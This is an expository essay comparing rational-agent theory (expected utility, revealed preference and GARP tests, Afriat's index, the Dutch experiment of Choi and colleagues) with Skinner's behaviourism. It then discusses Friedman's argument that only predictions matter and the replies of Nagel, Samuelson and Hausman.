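# Rational-agent theory as prediction or idealisation, and the comparison with Skinner's behaviourism

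## Rational-agent theory, Skinner's behaviourism and the question between them

Rational-agent theory is a family of models in which an agent has consistent preferences and beliefs and chooses the best available option according to them. Social scientists call it rational choice theory and apply it to shoppers, investors, governments and families; biologists apply it to foraging animals. Behaviourism is a programme in psychology that explains behaviour by the environment and the past consequences of actions, and does not treat inner mental states as basic causes. Its most influential version is that of the American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–1990). Both are general theories of why an agent does one thing rather than another. People often don't choose as rational-agent theory describes, and those who use the theory disagree about how much that matters.

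### Preference and utility

The theory starts from comparisons between options. An agent weakly prefers B to A if she considers B at least as good as A. If she weakly prefers each to the other, she is indifferent between them; if she weakly prefers B to A but not A to B, she strictly prefers B. Theorists then impose conditions, or axioms, on these comparisons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with two:

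- Completeness: for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A.

Whether completeness is a modest condition depends on what a preference is. Someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Her preferences are incomplete if a preference is a judgement, as most philosophers hold. Economists who work with revealed preference, meaning preference that they infer from choices or define by them, treat a preference as only a disposition to choose. On that view her preferences are almost automatically complete, because she has to choose something.

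When the options are finite in number, preferences are complete and transitive exactly when a theorist can assign each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. These numbers, called utilities, so far represent only the order of the options. For a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 300, 2 and 1. Averaging them is therefore meaningless. A fifty-fifty chance of utility 2 or 4 has an average of 3, which is higher than the 2.5 for a fifty-fifty chance of 0 or 5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the averages.

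### Lotteries and expected utility

Risky choices therefore call for utilities whose distances mean something. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern obtained them in 1944 from preferences over lotteries, options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. (The philosopher Frank Ramsey had the same idea in 1926.) If a lottery L yields outcomes O₁ to Oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and u gives the utility of each outcome, its expected utility is

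EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Expected utility theory is the version of rational-agent theory in which the agent prefers whichever lottery has the highest total.

For example, we can set the utility of Amsterdam, the traveller's worst option, at 0 and that of Cardiff, her best, at 1. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If this happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, so Bangkok also has utility 0.75.

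We can use Bangkok's utility of 0.75 to predict her choice between Bangkok and a new lottery with a 50% chance of Cardiff, a 30% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.725. This is less than 0.75, so if the theory is right about her, she will choose Bangkok. The choice of scale does not affect this prediction. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4 and the new lottery at 3.9.

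### What the representation theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern added two axioms to completeness and transitivity. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four ranks lotteries by a weighted sum, so they did not have to assume the sum itself.

One of the additions is continuity. If the agent ranks B between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. So no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble that includes it. Many people who say they would accept no chance of death for $10 would presumably cross a road, at some small risk of being killed, to pick up a $10 bill.

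The other is independence. Suppose the agent weakly prefers B to A. Then, for any third option C and any probability p, she must weakly prefer a lottery that yields B with probability p, and C otherwise, to one that yields A with probability p, and C otherwise. If the traveller likes Bangkok better than Amsterdam, she must like a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff at least as well as a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The chance of Cardiff is the same in both tosses, so it does not affect the comparison.

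The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences over a rich set of lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. Such preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. A theorist can therefore represent anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms as maximising expected utility.

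The theorist starts with the preferences and constructs utility numbers to represent them. The traveller may have turned down the lottery out of habit or on her sister's advice. As long as her preferences as a whole satisfy the axioms, the utility function exists, even if she has never calculated an expected utility. The economists Blume and Easley write in *Rationality* (2007) that only a "strawman" holds the stronger view that the mind runs an algorithm for maximising utility.

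The theorem also does not show that any actual person satisfies the axioms, which is a question for observation. It puts no limit on what a person may want, and it gives no way to compare how strongly different people want things. Two travellers may both place Bangkok three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in utility, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the other two cities.

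People rarely know the probabilities of outcomes outside games of chance, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases where they are unknown. He treated an option as assigning an outcome to each possible state of the world. For example, a walk without an umbrella is very comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. Savage derived a utility function and a probability function from a longer list of axioms. The probability function represents the agent's beliefs, which are inferred from her choices between bets. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than stake the same prize on tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely.

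This leaves open what the resulting functions describe. According to Blume and Easley, economists hold two views and often confuse them. On the consistency view, a preference ordering is another way of writing down a set of choices. Because this view assumes so little, someone's consistent choices from one collection of menus imply nothing about her choice from a menu outside it. On the intentional view, beliefs and desires are real mental states that lead to action. An investor, for example, buys a share because she believes it will rise and wants to be richer tomorrow. Blume and Easley observe that economists speak approvingly of the consistency view but in practice use the intentional one, because to explain a market they have to talk about what the people in it want.

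### Describing choice and recommending it

Theorists use the same axioms descriptively, to say how agents do choose, and normatively, to say how they should. Stefánsson writes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility theory to "explain, predict, and prescribe". Savage's early papers with the economist Milton Friedman were descriptive, and his 1954 book was normative.

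Theorists who use rational-agent theory to describe people interpret a broken axiom differently from those who use it to advise them. Suppose a man chooses A over C, C over B, and B over A. His choices are a failed prediction that counts against the theory if it was meant to describe him, but only a mistake on his part if it was meant to advise him.

Arguments that support one use of the theory need not support the other. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. The man above holds A. He prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, so he swaps A for B, then B for C, and then pays a dollar to swap C for A. He now has what he started with, less a dollar, and somebody could repeat the trades. This may be a good reason not to have such preferences, but it is not evidence that people lack them. Blume and Easley complain that many undergraduate textbooks nevertheless present the money pump as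 the prelude to a theory of what consumers actually buy. They contrast this with the claim that traders with incoherent beliefs lose their money and drop out of financial markets, which may be false but is a factual claim that market data can test.

### Skinner's programme

Skinner also wanted to predict and control behaviour, but he looked for its causes outside the agent. In his textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), in a chapter available as the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Why Organisms Behave* (2014), he argued that thirst does not help explain why an animal deprived of water drinks. If the evidence that the animal is thirsty is that it drinks, the explanation is empty. If the evidence is that it has had no water since yesterday, the lack of water already explains the drinking. An experimenter can also produce thirst only by external means, such as withholding water or feeding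 the animal salt. Skinner did not deny that thirst exists, but he considered inner states "not relevant in a functional analysis", meaning an account of behaviour as a function of external conditions that an experimenter can observe and change.

The argument assumes that an animal's circumstances and history determine its inner state. If deprivation determines thirst, and thirst determines drinking, then some law connects deprivation to drinking directly, and a psychologist can look for that law without studying thirst. This approach fails if the inner state also varies for other reasons.

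Skinner's standard demonstration takes a few minutes. A hungry pigeon stands in a quiet box with a food tray that opens electrically. The experimenter sights across the bird's head at a scale on the far wall, notes how high it normally holds its head, and picks a line that the head seldom reaches. From then on, the tray opens briefly whenever the head rises above that line. The pigeon immediately starts raising its head above the line more often. It also reaches higher lines, so the experimenter can raise the requirement, and within a minute or two the bird's head rarely drops below the first line.

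Skinner's vocabulary describes little more than what happens when a bird is fed for raising its head above a line. Reinforcement is a consequence, here the food, that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. An operant is a class of acts with a common effect on the environment, here all the movements that raise the head above the line. Skinner defined it as a class because reinforcement cannot change a movement that has already happened, only the frequency of similar ones later. If the food stops coming, the head-raising gradually dies away, which is called extinction. If food follows head-raising only when a lamp is on, the bird comes to raise its head only when the lamp is on.

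Skinner would not say that the pigeon had learned that stretching its neck brings food, since observers had seen only a change in how often it did so. He treated human purposes the same way. When a man opens drawers and lifts magazines, we say he is looking for his glasses, but on Skinner's account he is doing what has led to finding them before. Skinner explained an act by the outcomes that followed similar acts in the past, whereas an expected utility theorist explains it by the outcomes the agent expects.

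### Schedules of reinforcement

Most behaviour is rewarded only some of the time, and much of Skinner's laboratory work concerned the rules, or schedules, that determine when a reward follows. He described the main schedules in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957). In the experiments described there, a pigeon pecks at a small disc and a pen records every peck.

On a fixed-interval schedule, a pigeon gets food for its first peck after a set time, say ten minutes. It stops pecking after each meal, then starts slowly and speeds up as the ten minutes run out. If the interval varies at random around an average, these pauses disappear. In his textbook, Skinner reports that pigeons on an average interval of five minutes pecked two or three times a second for as long as fifteen hours, without pausing for more than about twenty seconds.

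On a fixed-ratio schedule, a bird gets food after a set number of pecks, as a pieceworker is paid after a set number of pieces. The bird pecks at a high rate and rests briefly after each meal. Skinner's colleagues W. H. Morse and Richard Herrnstein got a bird to work at 900 pecks per meal. When the experimenters disconnected the food, the bird pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours. A variable-ratio schedule sets only the average number of pecks, and a bird on one can peck five times a second for hours.

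Skinner attributed the differences to what the bird was doing when the food arrived. On an interval schedule, the chance that the next peck will produce food rises during a pause, so food tends to follow pauses. On a ratio schedule, food tends to follow bursts of pecking. He and Charles Ferster tested this on a variable-interval schedule by reinforcing only pecks that came after a pause of about three seconds. The pecking rate dropped at once, and it rose when they reinforced only pecks within rapid bursts.

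Slot machines also pay out on variable-ratio schedules. To explain why someone gambles, an expected utility theorist would look at the odds, the stakes and how much the gambler values the money or the excitement. Skinner looked at the schedule, and he considered the long-run gain or loss "almost irrelevant" to how effectively it keeps the gambler playing.

### Two attitudes to thoughts

People often take behaviourism to be the view that there are no thoughts, or that science must ignore them. Skinner held neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes methodological behaviourism, which it associates with John Watson, from Skinner's own "radical" kind. A methodological behaviourist restricts psychology to what several observers can check. Thoughts and feelings are private, so they are no part of the subject, whatever they may be. (Analytical behaviourism, a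 doctrine in philosophy, is different again: it concerns the meaning of mental words, and equates having a belief with being disposed to behave in certain ways.)

Radical behaviourism readmits thoughts to psychology as a form of behaviour. In a 1945 passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, Skinner insisted that the distinction between public and private is not the same as the distinction between physical and mental. On this view, talking to oneself is talking too quietly for others to hear, and a thought cannot be the final explanation of an action. If a woman walks home because she decided to, the psychologist must still explain her decision by her circumstances and history, as he would explain the walking.

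Skinner explained even self-knowledge this way. Parents can teach a child the word "red" because they can see the red thing too, but they cannot see a headache, so they have to rely on outward signs. Skinner concluded that our vocabulary for inner states is bound to be unreliable, which is why nobody can refute a man who claims to have a headache to avoid a chore, and why the man himself may be unsure what he feels.

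### The question

The two theories often explain the same facts. If two agencies offer the same service and one answers its telephone more often, people will mostly ring that one. Rational-agent theory explains this by people's desire for an answer and their belief about where to get it, while Skinner explained it by which of their past calls were answered. In his 1990 article *Rational Choice Theory*, the psychologist Herrnstein even treated "utility" and "reinforcement" as synonyms. He noted that neither can be observed directly, and that theorists of both schools infer them from the behaviour they want to explain.

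It is hard to say when rational-agent theory has gone wrong. Herrnstein reports that its proponents regard it much as physicists regard Newton's laws of motion. They think behaviour would conform to the theory but for the psychological counterparts of friction and wind. If so, a person who departs from the theory does not refute it, just as a falling feather does not refute Newton. But a theorist who can explain departures by adding hidden motives or miscalculations can accommodate nearly any behaviour. Herrnstein compares such repairs to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to the planets' orbits to make their models fit. He also points out that Copernicus, who was right that the planets orbit the sun, used epicycles too, so the need for repairs does not by itself discredit a theory.

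Friedman argued that rational-agent theory should be judged by its forecasts and that unrealistic assumptions are no objection to it. Others regard the theory as an idealisation, a deliberately false assumption that is useful in some other way, perhaps as a standard for decisions or as a means of making sense of what people do. On that view a failed forecast may not count against the theory, but its defenders then need to explain what would count as failure.

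Behaviourism is the usual comparison for rational-agent theory because it was also a general and productive theory of behaviour with a simple picture of the agent, yet it lost its leading place in psychology. Revealed preference also resembles behaviourism in treating preferences as redescriptions of what people do. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, observe that this behaviourist view remains influential among economists long after psychologists gave it up.

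## What behaviour the theory rules out

A theory makes predictions only if some possible behaviour would contradict it. Critics of rational-agent theory have long complained that no behaviour would contradict it, because theorists infer utility from choices and can always find a utility function that fits the choices they have seen. The crudest way to do this is to assign a utility of 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything she could have done instead.

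### The charge of unfalsifiability

Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, separates two claims that economists often conflate. The first is that people maximise an observable payoff, usually money. Experiments have refuted this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive offer, but many responders reject low offers.

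The second claim is that people maximise utility. Hodgson argues that no evidence can refute it, because nobody can observe utility. A theorist can suppose that the responder cares about fairness, or that someone who takes $10 for certain over a 2% chance of $1,000, worth $20 on average, dislikes risk. If she picks a gamble worth $4 on average over one worth $5, the theorist can suppose that she enjoys losing.

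Inconsistency is just as hard to establish. A diner who orders steak rather than fish one evening and fish rather than steak the next may have seen a television report about mad cow disease in between. If someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, a theorist can say that she made the comparisons at different times and so was dealing with two slightly different things, Z₁ and Z₂. She then prefers X to Y, Y to Z₁, and Z₂ to X, which is not a cycle. Hodgson states the general point by writing utility as U = f(X, E), where X is what a person consumes and E is everything else about her circumstances. E is never exactly the same twice, so even if f never changes, a change in E could always explain an apparent inconsistency in her choices of X.

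Hodgson considers utility maximisation untestable but not tautological. People might in fact maximise nothing, though we could never establish this by observation. He accepts that every science relies on some untestable claims, such as the principle that every event has a cause, but he objects that a claim that fits everything explains very little. The economist Gordon Tullock applied the textbook utility function to organisms from bacteria to bears, and Hodgson thinks we can't learn much about people in particular from a theory that broad.

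One defence is to forbid theorists from explaining changes in behaviour by changes in taste. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person, and explaining differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. If someone listens to more and more music, the economist can't say that she has come to like it more, but can say that practice has made her better at enjoying it, so that an hour of listening now gives her more of what she always wanted. But her skill at enjoying music is as hard to observe as her taste for it, so a theorist could adjust it to fit her behaviour just as easily. Fixing tastes therefore makes the theory testable only if the theorist also fixes the list of things that the tastes are about.

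### A pattern that consistent buyers cannot produce

Economists who study revealed preference do fix the list. They record the prices and quantities of certain goods and assume that the buyer's preferences over those quantities stay the same. Paul Samuelson started this work in 1938 with the idea that a shopper who buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B reveals a preference for A over B (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). If she also reveals a preference for B over C, she indirectly reveals a preference for A over C.

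The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) applies to a consumer's whole record of purchases. It requires that if she has revealed a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain of choices, she never buys B when A would have cost less.

A shopper who buys only apples and pears can violate it in two days:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | What it costs | What the other day's basket would have cost |
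|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 apple, 4 pears | 1×1 + 4×2 = 9 | 4×1 + 1×2 = 6 |
| Day 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 1 pear | 4×2 + 1×1 = 9 | 1×2 + 4×1 = 6 |

On each day she buys mostly the fruit that has become expensive. If she always wants more fruit, no utility function fits both purchases. On day 1 she could have bought 4 apples and 1 pear and had 3 left to spend on more fruit, so the basket she chose that day must have a higher utility than 4 apples and 1 pear. By the same reasoning, her purchase on day 2 means that 4 apples and 1 pear have a higher utility than the day 1 basket.

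The test has to assume that the shopper wants more fruit, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could buy any of them. A utility function that gives every basket the same number therefore fits any purchases. So even this test relies on an auxiliary assumption, an added claim without which the general theory predicts little.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, given this assumption, GARP captures everything that utility maximisation implies about such a record. A finite list of purchases at known prices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function on which more is better fits every purchase. An economist can therefore test whether a shopper maximises utility without guessing her utility function, by comparing the costs of the baskets, linking the comparisons into chains and looking for a contradiction. Afriat's theorem also shows that if any such function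 fits the purchases, so does a concave one, on which further additions to a basket never bring increasing returns in utility. Economists therefore cannot use purchases at fixed prices to confirm or refute concavity, which they often assume.

A shopper who slips by a penny fails GARP, so Afriat proposed an index of how badly a record fails. We multiply each day's spending by a number e between 0 and 1, and count a purchase as preferred to another basket only if the shopper could have bought that basket with the reduced sum. The index is the highest e at which the contradiction disappears. At e = 0.9, the apple and pear buyer has 8.1 a day. The other basket costs 6, so her purchases still conflict. At e = 6/9 she has exactly 6, just enough for the other basket, so she may be indifferent between the two and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 6/9, or about 0.67. If the ratio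 of the other basket's cost to her spending had differed between the two days, the index would be the higher ratio, because removing one of the two comparisons is enough to remove the contradiction.

In this example, she wastes a third of her budget, which is the gap between her score of 0.67 and a perfect score of 1. Echenique, Lee and Shum measure such waste as a money pump. A trader could buy each basket for 6 on the day it is cheap and sell it to her for 9 on the day she wants it. He would make 6 in total, which is also a third of the 18 she spends.

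### Forecasts from past purchases

GARP also restricts what a shopper will do next. Suppose we have seen only day 1, when she bought 1 apple and 4 pears, and we want to forecast day 2, when she will again spend 9. Her day 1 basket would cost only 6 on day 2, so she must prefer whatever she buys for 9. It therefore can't be a basket she could have afforded on day 1, because she chose the old basket over those. A basket of 3 apples and 3 pears, which costs 9 on day 2, would also have cost 9 on day 1, and any basket on the day 2 budget with more apples would have cost less on day 1. So she must buy fewer than 3 apples, although she could afford 4.5.

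This is a real prediction, and it needed no information about how much she likes apples. It is also loose, because she might buy two apples or none. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe such forecasts and point out that the range can narrow but never widens as economists observe more purchases.

### How often random choices would pass

Passing a test that almost everybody would pass anyway is poor evidence for the theory. Suppose a shopper with no preferences at all picks a random point on each day's budget line. She contradicts herself only if she buys fewer than 3 apples on day 1, when she could afford 9, and more than 3 on day 2, when she could afford 4.5. Each has a probability of 1/3, so both happen with a probability of 1/9, and she passes the test eight times out of nine.

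The economist Stephen Bronars turned this idea into a standard benchmark in 1987. He imagined random shoppers who face the same budgets as the real ones and calculated how often they would violate GARP. That frequency is the test's power, here 1/9. Power rises with the number of purchases and depends heavily on the budgets. If a household's income grows quickly while prices barely move, each year's budget contains everything it could have bought the year before, and no pattern of spending can violate GARP. Echenique and colleagues preferred supermarket data partly because supermarket prices change often relative to what households spend.

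Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, observe that a pass might be a triumph for economic theory or a sign that almost anything passes. To tell these apart they use a measure due to the economist Reinhard Selten:

predictive success = pass rate − (1 − power)

The term in brackets is the share of random shoppers who would pass. If every real shopper passed the two-day fruit test, predictive success would be only 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. A value near 1 means people pass a demanding test, and a value near 0 means they do about as well as random choosers. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large survey of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change one's view of how well the theory performs.

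More recent work goes further in requiring strong evidence before counting a consumer's choices as support for the theory. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) start from the hypothesis that a consumer chooses at random, and conclude that she approximately maximises utility only if her purchases give them reason to reject it. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) warn that ten grocery trips may be too few to reveal irrationality, just as a student may pass a ten-question exam by guessing.

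A shopper who spends half her money on apples and half on pears purely out of habit will never violate GARP, because her purchases maximise the number of apples times the number of pears. So a high score against Bronars's benchmark is good evidence that people don't choose at random, but much weaker evidence that they weigh up their options.

### The scores of 1,182 Dutch adults

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a test with far more power than the fruit example. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands and ran the experiment online. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one by choosing a point on a line on a graph. The slope of the line set the relative prices. One line, for example, might let her put 80 points in blue, 40 in red, or a mixture,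 so that each red point meant giving up two blue ones. After each round, the computer drew one of the two accounts, with equal chances, but did not tell her which. At the end, it picked one round at random and paid her a euro for every four points she had put in the account drawn in that round.

This design partly answers Hodgson. The goods are points in two accounts, the odds are known, and the rounds follow one another in a single questionnaire. A theorist could still attribute a contradiction to a change in E, but would have to identify something that changed the participant's tastes between one line and the next.

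Participants averaged 0.881 on Afriat's index, so budgets would have to shrink by about 12% to remove the average participant's contradictions. Choi and colleagues compared this with 25,000 simulated participants who chose at random, who averaged 0.659 and all violated GARP at least once. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones.

Only 269 participants, or 22.8%, made no inconsistent choices. There is no natural cutoff for a good enough score, but the economist Hal Varian has suggested 0.95, and 45.2% of participants exceeded that. Exact utility maximisation therefore fails to describe more than three in four of these people, though random choice is a much worse description of most of them. The theory's defenders can reasonably call it a good approximation here, but they need to say how large an error they would accept.

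The average score was 0.920 among participants under 35 and 0.843 among those aged 65 and over. It was 0.899 in the most educated group and 0.863 in the least educated. In an earlier laboratory version with 50 rounds, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, so researchers who test only people at universities may overestimate how well the general population would score.

Choi and colleagues also compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of the person who mainly handled each household's finances. After allowing for income, education, age, occupation and family structure, they found that a score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more wealth. The figure changed little when they added further measures of people's circumstances, preferences and beliefs. They interpret the score as a measure of decision-making ability that matters outside the laboratory. But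 the main analysis, which covered 517 households, shows a correlation. People who are careful in general may both save more and take more trouble over an online experiment, and the score seems to reflect something lasting about a person under either explanation.

Choi and colleagues thus use the index normatively, to grade the participants' decisions and not the theory.

Foolish choices can also earn a perfect score. Someone who puts every point into the blue account in every round is consistent, since she maximises the number of blue points. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever blue points cost more, she could get better prospects for the same budget by switching to red. To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues gave each choice a mirror image, with the colours of the accounts swapped, and scored the real and mirrored choices together. The two fruit baskets are mirror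 images in this sense. A participant who puts 1 point in an account where points cost 1, and 4 points in an account where they cost 2, contradicts her mirrored choice and scores 6/9 on a single decision.

The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733 under this stricter test. It could not have risen, because adding observations can only add contradictions. The stricter test assumes that participants care about the money and not about the colour of the account. This assumption is very mild, but it rules out much behaviour that consistency alone allows.

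### What consistency predicts and what other assumptions add

Revealed-preference theory thus answers part of Hodgson's charge, but one of its own theorems confirms another part. Crawford and De Rock report that Varian proved in 1988 that utility maximisation is untestable if all the prices or all the quantities of even one good are missing from the record, because some set of missing values will make any shopper's choices consistent. Hodgson's E works like such a good. Any behaviour fits the claim that someone maximises some utility function over some things, recorded or not. The claim that she has stable preferences over these particular goods, and wants more of them, rules out some choices that the Dutch participants often made.

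Choosing the list of goods already takes judgement. Blume and Easley describe a hungry but polite dinner guest who takes the second-largest piece of whatever is on the plate. Offered a small, a medium and a large piece, he takes the medium one. If the large piece has gone, he takes the small one. If we describe the options by size alone, he seems to have reversed his preference between small and medium. He is consistent if we treat taking the largest piece left as a different option from taking the same piece when a larger one remains. A theorist who redescribes the options like this after every surprise makes the theory unfalsifiable again, but one who settles the description beforehand and keeps it for the next dinner has made a new prediction.

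Consistency over a fixed list does not even imply that people buy less of something when its price rises. Suppose the price of bread goes up and a shopper receives just enough extra money to keep buying her old basket. If she spends it all, consistency implies that she will not buy more bread than before, because a basket with more bread would have cost less than her old one at the old prices, and she passed it over then. Without the extra money, she could consistently give up meat and buy more bread. To predict that she will buy less bread, an economist also has to assume that she would not buy less of it if she were richer.

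Most of the theory's familiar predictions need additions of this sort. Blume and Easley stress that rationality does not imply selfishness, full information or correct beliefs. Nor does it imply expected utility theory, which adds the independence axiom and so forbids more, including the choices between gambles in the Allais paradox. This makes expected utility theory easier to test. In simulations by Gauthier and colleagues, small departures from it took far fewer observations to detect than small departures from utility maximisation in general. Hodgson says that all of Becker's "predictions" about human behaviour depend on assumptions beyond utility maximisation, and makes the same complaint about the rational-actor model as a whole in *Rationality versus program-based behavior*.

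Hodgson acknowledges that scientists can rarely test a hypothesis without auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, it is therefore hard to tell whether the hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption is at fault. Crawford and De Rock describe a way to tell for purchases. If a shopper's record satisfies GARP but fails the stricter test for a particular kind of utility function, the fault is in the added restriction, not in the assumption that she is consistent. Similarly, the rejected offers in the ultimatum game count against the assumption that people want only money. But if responders had accepted every offer, much of the credit for the successful prediction would have belonged to that assumption too.

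## The argument that only predictions matter

Critics have told economists for more than a century that nobody thinks the way their models describe. The most influential reply is Milton Friedman's. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that such criticism is beside the point. Hausman (2012), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, observes that methodologists have had few kind words for the essay, yet its influence persists. The argument has four steps:

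1. A science such as economics aims to predict.
2. Important theories have false assumptions, because they explain a lot by leaving most things out.
3. So the realism of a theory's assumptions is no test of the theory. Only its predictions are.
4. The assumption that firms maximise their returns predicts well.

If only predictions matter, economists are entitled to say that agents behave as if they maximised utility or profit, whatever goes on in their heads.

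### Leaves, billiard players and firms

Friedman supposes that each leaf on a tree is positioned as if it wanted the most sunlight, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free spot. This hypothesis predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so on the northern slope of a hill or where something shades the south side. These predictions are correct, although leaves know no physics and cannot move. Friedman does not count this against the hypothesis, because it is only about where the leaves are.

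He treats an expert billiard player in the same way. We could probably predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he judges every angle by eye, instantly solves the equations of motion and strikes the ball accordingly. If we ask how he does it, the player may say that he just figures it out, and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure.

Friedman's main economic example is the firm. To maximise profit, a firm should expand production until one more unit would cost as much to make as it brings in. Managers do not solve equations to find that point, and they may well say that they simply charge their average cost. Friedman gives such testimony no weight as a test of the theory. He compares it to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives.

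### Prediction as the aim

Friedman counts claims about the past, as well as forecasts, as predictions. If a theory implies that something happened in 1906, and a search of the records shows that it did, the theory has passed a test.

Scientific realists think this aim is too narrow, because they want science to discover truths and explain things as well. Hausman (2008), in *The Philosophy of Economics*, points out that realists can still use false theories. Sailors navigated by Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the earth at the centre, for centuries after astronomers had refuted it. A realist can use it too, without concluding that it is as good as a theory that gets the solar system right.

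Friedman answers this in his discussion of the leaves. He agrees that there is a better hypothesis, which is that sunlight helps leaves grow, so more of them survive where there is more sun. But he says it is better because it belongs to a more general theory that has passed tests on many other phenomena, not because its assumptions are more realistic. In effect, he treats the better explanation as the one that predicts more widely. A realist would reply that the biological theory predicts more widely because it is true. This disagreement is hard to settle, but it matters little to someone who only wants to forecast prices, and the most damaging objections to Friedman's argument accept his aim of prediction.

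### What "unrealistic" means

Friedman wrote that truly important hypotheses have assumptions that are "wildly inaccurate descriptive representations of reality", though he added in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee an important theory. To show that complete realism is hopeless, he said that a fully realistic theory of the wheat market would have to cover the soil, the weather, the coins that traders use and the colour of each trader's eyes.

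His other illustration is the law of falling bodies. An object dropped in a vacuum falls a distance of s = ½gt² in t seconds, where g is about 32 feet per second per second. The formula works for a compact ball dropped from a roof, where air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch, but fails badly for a feather at the same pressure. It also fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the air there is thinner and so closer to a vacuum, because the ball reaches its top speed long before it lands. We therefore have to test where the formula works to decide whether 15 pounds is close enough to zero.

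The philosopher Ernest Nagel replied in 1963 that Friedman had conflated several meanings of "unrealistic". A statement may be unrealistic because it is incomplete, because it is false, or because it describes an ideal case, such as a perfect vacuum, that no actual object quite fits. The wheat market shows only that every theory is incomplete. An economist who leaves out the colour of traders' eyes has said nothing false, but one who assumes that firms know their future costs has. The law of falling bodies is true of an ideal case, and physicists also have a more general theory for calculating how much air resistance will make a real object depart from that case. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, similarly finds Friedman's essay ambiguous about what being unrealistic means, and thinks readers can combine its inconsistent elements into several different positions.

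Given Nagel's distinction, Friedman's second step no longer seems paradoxical, but part of it still holds. Some assumptions are plainly false but harmless, and a critic needs a way to identify them. Friedman asks why ignoring the size of a firm's costs should be more unrealistic than ignoring the colour of its managers' eyes. The obvious answer is that costs affect what firms do more than eye colour does, and he points out that we know this only from comparing predictions that include costs with predictions that leave them out.

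### Looking at the engine

The economist Paul Samuelson objected in 1963 that a theory's assumptions are among its consequences, since every statement implies itself. If a theory assumes that managers calculate the cost of one more unit, and they do not, then the theory has a false consequence. Anyone who judges theories by their consequences has to count that against it. Samuelson advised keeping whatever part of the theory has true consequences and dropping the rest.

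Friedman's essay already contained a reply. A theory should be judged only by the phenomena that economists designed it to explain, and they designed the theory of the firm to explain prices and output, not what managers think. Which statements count as assumptions also depends on the purpose. An economist may assume that firms want monopoly power in order to predict how they will set prices. A prosecutor who suspects the same firms of conspiracy wants to establish their aims, and will check that assumption against their letters and memoranda.

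The reply is fair, provided that economists say beforehand which phenomena the theory covers. If they narrow its scope after each failure to exclude that failure, they protect the theory in the same way as a theorist who redescribes a dinner guest's options whenever the guest makes a surprising choice.

Hausman's objection concerns cases where nobody has yet tested the relevant predictions. Suppose we want a used car only to drive safely, economically and comfortably. By Friedman's reasoning, the only test of the car is a drive, and anything a mechanic finds under the bonnet is irrelevant. But the buyer wants to know how the car will run next winter, and a drive around the block shows her only how it runs today. If a mechanic finds a cracked hose, that is evidence about how the car will run next winter. The buyer would have no reason to look at the engine if she could observe everything the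 car would ever do. Economists are in a similar position when they use a theory in new circumstances, such as after a change in the law, where it has no record.

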